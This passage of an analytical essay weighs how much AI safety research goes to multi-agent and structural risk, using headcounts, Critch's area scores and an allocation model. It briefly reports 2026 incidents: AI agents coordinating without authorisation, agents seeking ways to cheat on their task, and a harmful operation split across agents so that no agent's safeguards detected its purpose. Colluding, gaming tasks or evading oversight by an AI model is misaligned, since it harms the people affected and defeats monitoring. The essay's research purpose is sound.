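| Multi-agent, 2025 review | 20–25 (0.9–1.8%) | 49–155 (4.3–5.4%) |
| Structural, McAleese 2025 | 41 of 1,093 (3.8%) | 328 of 1,093 (30%) |

For McAleese's list, the broad rule adds these people to the original 11:

- 11 who work on AI control
- 5 at Alignment of Complex Systems
- 5 at the Center on Long-Term Risk
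- 3 at the Cooperative AI Foundation, using Leech's figure
- 19 at the AI Objectives Institute and the Meaning Alignment Institute, which both work on plural values.

The total rises from 604 to 628 because 24 of these people weren't in the technical table. For the 2025 review, the broad rule adds four agendas to the original six: control, weak-to-strong generalisation, AIs that supervise other AIs, and tests for hidden messages in a model's output. Debate would also qualify, but it has no staff estimate.

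The structural and multi-agent rows shouldn't be added together. The AI Objectives Institute is in both, and the two kinds of risk overlap anyway.

Multi-agent work is a small part of the technical field under every counting rule, but how much that matters for a career choice is less clear. On 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, multi-agent work scores 2.1 points higher than interpretability (122 people) under the narrow rule, which counts 11 people, and 0.7 points higher under the broad rule, which counts 54. Both gaps are close calls by the charity's own standard, so scale and solvability could easily reverse the ranking.

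### The case that the field neglects these risks

Critch made an early and detailed version of this argument in the 2020 post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. Most alignment research concerned one person and one AI system, and Critch thought that solving alignment for that case would not be enough to keep humanity safe. Making this point was about half of Critch's motivation for writing the post.

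Critch scored ten research areas from 0 to 10 for how much they would help prevent an existential catastrophe and for how neglected they were. Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective". Six of the areas are below.

| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
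| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Computational social choice studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several AI systems together by trial and error. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score because companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast machines that might endanger people. Even research on cooperation could backfire if the machines learned to cooperate with each other and exclude humans.

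Critch's argument doesn't support all the work covered by the narrow count. He favours work on accountability and social choice, which the narrow rule excludes, and is wary of some research that the rule includes.

Critch rated the four areas that involve several people or several AIs as more helpful than the other six, but only slightly more neglected. The average helpfulness scores are 5.8 for the four and 3.8 for the six, and the average neglect scores for 2020 are 4.8 and 4.5. Social choice and fairness were already established academic subjects, although few of their researchers would appear in a headcount of AI safety organisations.

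Critch expected technical work to help mainly by making regulation possible. A company can tell a regulator that a demand for accountability is unreasonable if nobody knows how to build an accountable system, but that excuse is much weaker once researchers have published a method. Counting all structural work as governance would therefore miss technical work aimed at reducing structural risk.

Solving problems involving one person and one AI could also make things worse by speeding up the deployment of powerful systems, according to *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. The world might then have many people and many AIs interacting before anyone had prepared for it. In the discussion of the 2020 post, Critch added that giving everyone an AI that faithfully serves them increases each person's power but doesn't by itself make society more stable.

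Hammond and colleagues call multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". Part of their evidence is that developers test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. Groups of AI agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to military commanders. Their proposed remedies include testing groups of models for collusion and manipulation, and designing secure ways for agents to interact.

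By 2026, real cases supported the argument. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses three from the preceding year. In two, AI agents coordinated with each other in ways nobody had authorised. In the third, a hacking group split a harmful operation into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents, so that no agent's safeguards detected the overall purpose.

Anderson's main lesson is that a group of agents can lack the safety properties of its members. An agent that would refuse a harmful job may still complete one innocent-looking piece of it. Checking each agent separately won't reveal this, and Anderson found hardly any tests of groups in the safety reports that companies publish with new models. The scarcity of these tests fits the low headcounts. If the 100 people at McAleese's three evaluation organisations had spent much of their time on groups of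 agents in 2025, such tests should have been more common a year later.

Large numbers of agents also raise the standard that each one has to meet. If n independent actions each have a probability p of being safe, the probability that all of them are safe is:

P = pⁿ

Critch calculated that if each action has about a 99.99994% chance of being safe, a million actions have only a 55% chance of all being safe. This holds only if failures are independent, but copies of the same model are likely to fail in the same circumstances. Correlation makes it more likely that nothing goes wrong, but when something does, many agents may fail at once. Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate this danger and recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

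Anderson also works for the Cooperative AI Foundation and ends by inviting researchers to join it. The foundation has an interest in more people working on the subject, but the reports of the incidents came from the AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, so they don't depend on the foundation's interpretation.

### Why a small share might be right

Making each agent safe could solve most of the problem. A commenter on Critch's post argued that AI systems may try to do things that nobody wants. If developers could control what a system tries to do, that risk would fall regardless of how many systems there were. Aligned systems could also help people negotiate and draft agreements, which would reduce conflict between the systems' owners.

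The 2026 incidents partly support this reply. Anderson says agents in one of the groups probably wouldn't have found the others unless they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task. The company had also switched off its monitoring for that test and used models with weaker refusals. Better behaviour from each agent might therefore have prevented the incident. The hacking case is different because each agent could follow its rules and still contribute to the harm.

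A second commenter asked why anybody would rely entirely on single-system alignment when multi-agent work was so neglected. The first replied that the question was whether multi-agent work was more important even before considering neglect, as Critch seemed to think. A headcount can't answer that question because it only indicates how neglected the work is.

Another reply is that governance already deals with structural problems. The first commenter agreed with Critch that society would need better institutions, but thought people should improve them directly and that computer scientists weren't the best people to do it. On this view, it isn't alarming that the technical table lists two people working on lock-in, because the non-technical table includes the other 39 people in the strict count and perhaps hundreds more.

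This works better for structural risk than for multi-agent risk. A policy institute can study an arms race without knowing much about machine learning, but it can't easily find out whether a thousand trading agents will collude. Hammond and colleagues hope governance will complement technical research on such questions. They list liability rules, limits on deployment and tests of groups of agents as possible tools, though someone still has to develop the tests.

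Multi-agent research may also be unusually difficult. One forum post argued for large experiments in which many AI agents interact, and called this the most valuable extra work its author knew of. But the post also noted that running many agents is expensive, that researchers would need AI to interpret the results, and that a short experiment may not predict what happens over years in a real economy. Making the experiment more realistic, for instance by giving the agents internet access, also makes it more dangerous.

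The post set three conditions for the work to matter: no single AI gets so far ahead that the others become irrelevant, single-agent alignment goes reasonably well, and advanced AIs don't solve their coordination problems by themselves. It put the probability of the third condition at 65%, at least for catastrophic conflict, and gave no figures for the other two. If those are each 50% likely and all three are independent, the work matters in about 16% of cases. Someone who is very pessimistic about alignment, or who expects one AI to take over quickly, has a reason to put much less into multi-agent research.

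Researchers in the field acknowledge some of these doubts. For the 2024 review, Conitzer's lab criticized its own plan for having an impact as "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

Indirect work matters here too. Companies want fleets of agents that work well together, and Critch expected that multi-agent reinforcement learning would not be neglected at all by 2030. Much of that effort will go into making agents more capable, but some will also reduce miscoordination, since agents that get in each other's way are bad products. This commercial work is less likely to fix collusion and conflict between different companies' agents, because one company might profit from them.

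Even perfect agreement about the headcounts wouldn't tell us the right share. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, and that the field has two areas:

B = k₁ log R₁ + k₂ log R₂

R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of people in each area, and k₁ and k₂ measure how much good a given percentage increase in effort does there. Moving one person from the second area to the first gains about k₁/R₁ and loses about k₂/R₂. The best split makes these equal, which means that each area's share of people should match its share of k:

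R₁ / (R₁ + R₂) = k₁ / (k₁ + k₂)

If multi-agent work has 2.5% of the total k, the ideal share of researchers is also 2.5%. If it has 10%, about 60 of McAleese's 604 technical researchers should be working on it, instead of 16. The headcounts measure R but not k. People who call the area neglected are claiming that its share of k is larger than its share of researchers, and they have to support that with arguments about scale and difficulty.

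Asking experts is one way to estimate k. *Expert Survey* asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 technical safety and security research areas. The areas they rated most promising concerned early warning and monitoring, including tests for dangerous capabilities and better oversight of AI agents. Such ratings are closer to k than a headcount is, but they can't be turned directly into percentages of staff, because an area rated 8 doesn't necessarily deserve twice as many people as one rated 4. The experts may also favour the areas they know, which would repeat any existing imbalance.

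### Did the idea of a lone superintelligence cause the imbalance?

Some researchers think the field neglected multi-agent risk because its early researchers imagined a single AI becoming far more capable than everything else. If one system will control the future, its goals matter much more than its relations with other systems. In Leech's 2023 review, the Alignment of Complex Systems group described its work as an alternative to "the current singleton focus" (a singleton is one agent that dominates the world). *Theory for aligning multiple AIs* similarly contrasts its subject with traditional safety work on idealised individual agents. According to the forum post on large experiments, the reason people most often gave for dismissing multi-agent research was that they expected a lone superintelligence.

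These statements are better evidence about motives than any headcount, but they all come from people who want more multi-agent work. The counts show which areas people work in, which could have several different causes.

The changes between 2022 and 2025 are weak evidence that the idea of a lone superintelligence was not the main thing holding multi-agent work back. MIRI, which did more than almost any other group to spread that idea, had 10 of McAleese's 277 technical researchers in 2022, more than all three multi-agent groups combined. By 2025 it had ended its technical research, and most of the field was running experiments on ordinary chatbots. If the idea had been the main obstacle, multi-agent work's share should probably have risen, but it stayed at 2.5%. However, the newer researchers may have inherited methods designed for a single system without holding the belief behind them.

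A race to build the first superintelligence is a structural risk, and people who expect the winner to control everything have an especially strong reason to prevent it. MIRI's shift to advocacy is consistent with this. The idea of a lone superintelligence may therefore have reduced work on interacting AIs while increasing work on competition between the companies and countries building AI.

The counts also fit much simpler explanations. Hammond's report gives two, the rarity of advanced multi-agent systems and the unsolved single-agent problem. Leech unintentionally suggested a third by describing interpretability as an excellent way into the field with plenty of ready-made projects. A student with a few months and an open model can start one of these right away. Until recently, a comparable project on a large population of capable agents would have been much harder to set up.

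Funding could be another reason the subfield is small. A subfield that relies heavily on one funder may not grow, whatever its researchers believe about superintelligence. The 2023 and 2024 reviews list Polaris Ventures as a funder, or probable funder, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, Conitzer's lab and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Large AI companies, governments and several foundations funded interpretability and evaluations.

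Changes in the field after 2026 should help separate these explanations. Groups of capable agents are now common, and Anderson reports that AI companies are training agents to work in teams. If multi-agent safety work grows quickly while researchers' expectations about a lone superintelligence stay the same, the earlier lack of such systems was probably the main obstacle. If it grows mostly among people who have stopped expecting one AI to dominate, that expectation was more of an obstacle. Telling the two apart would take a new headcount and a survey of what researchers work on and what they expect.
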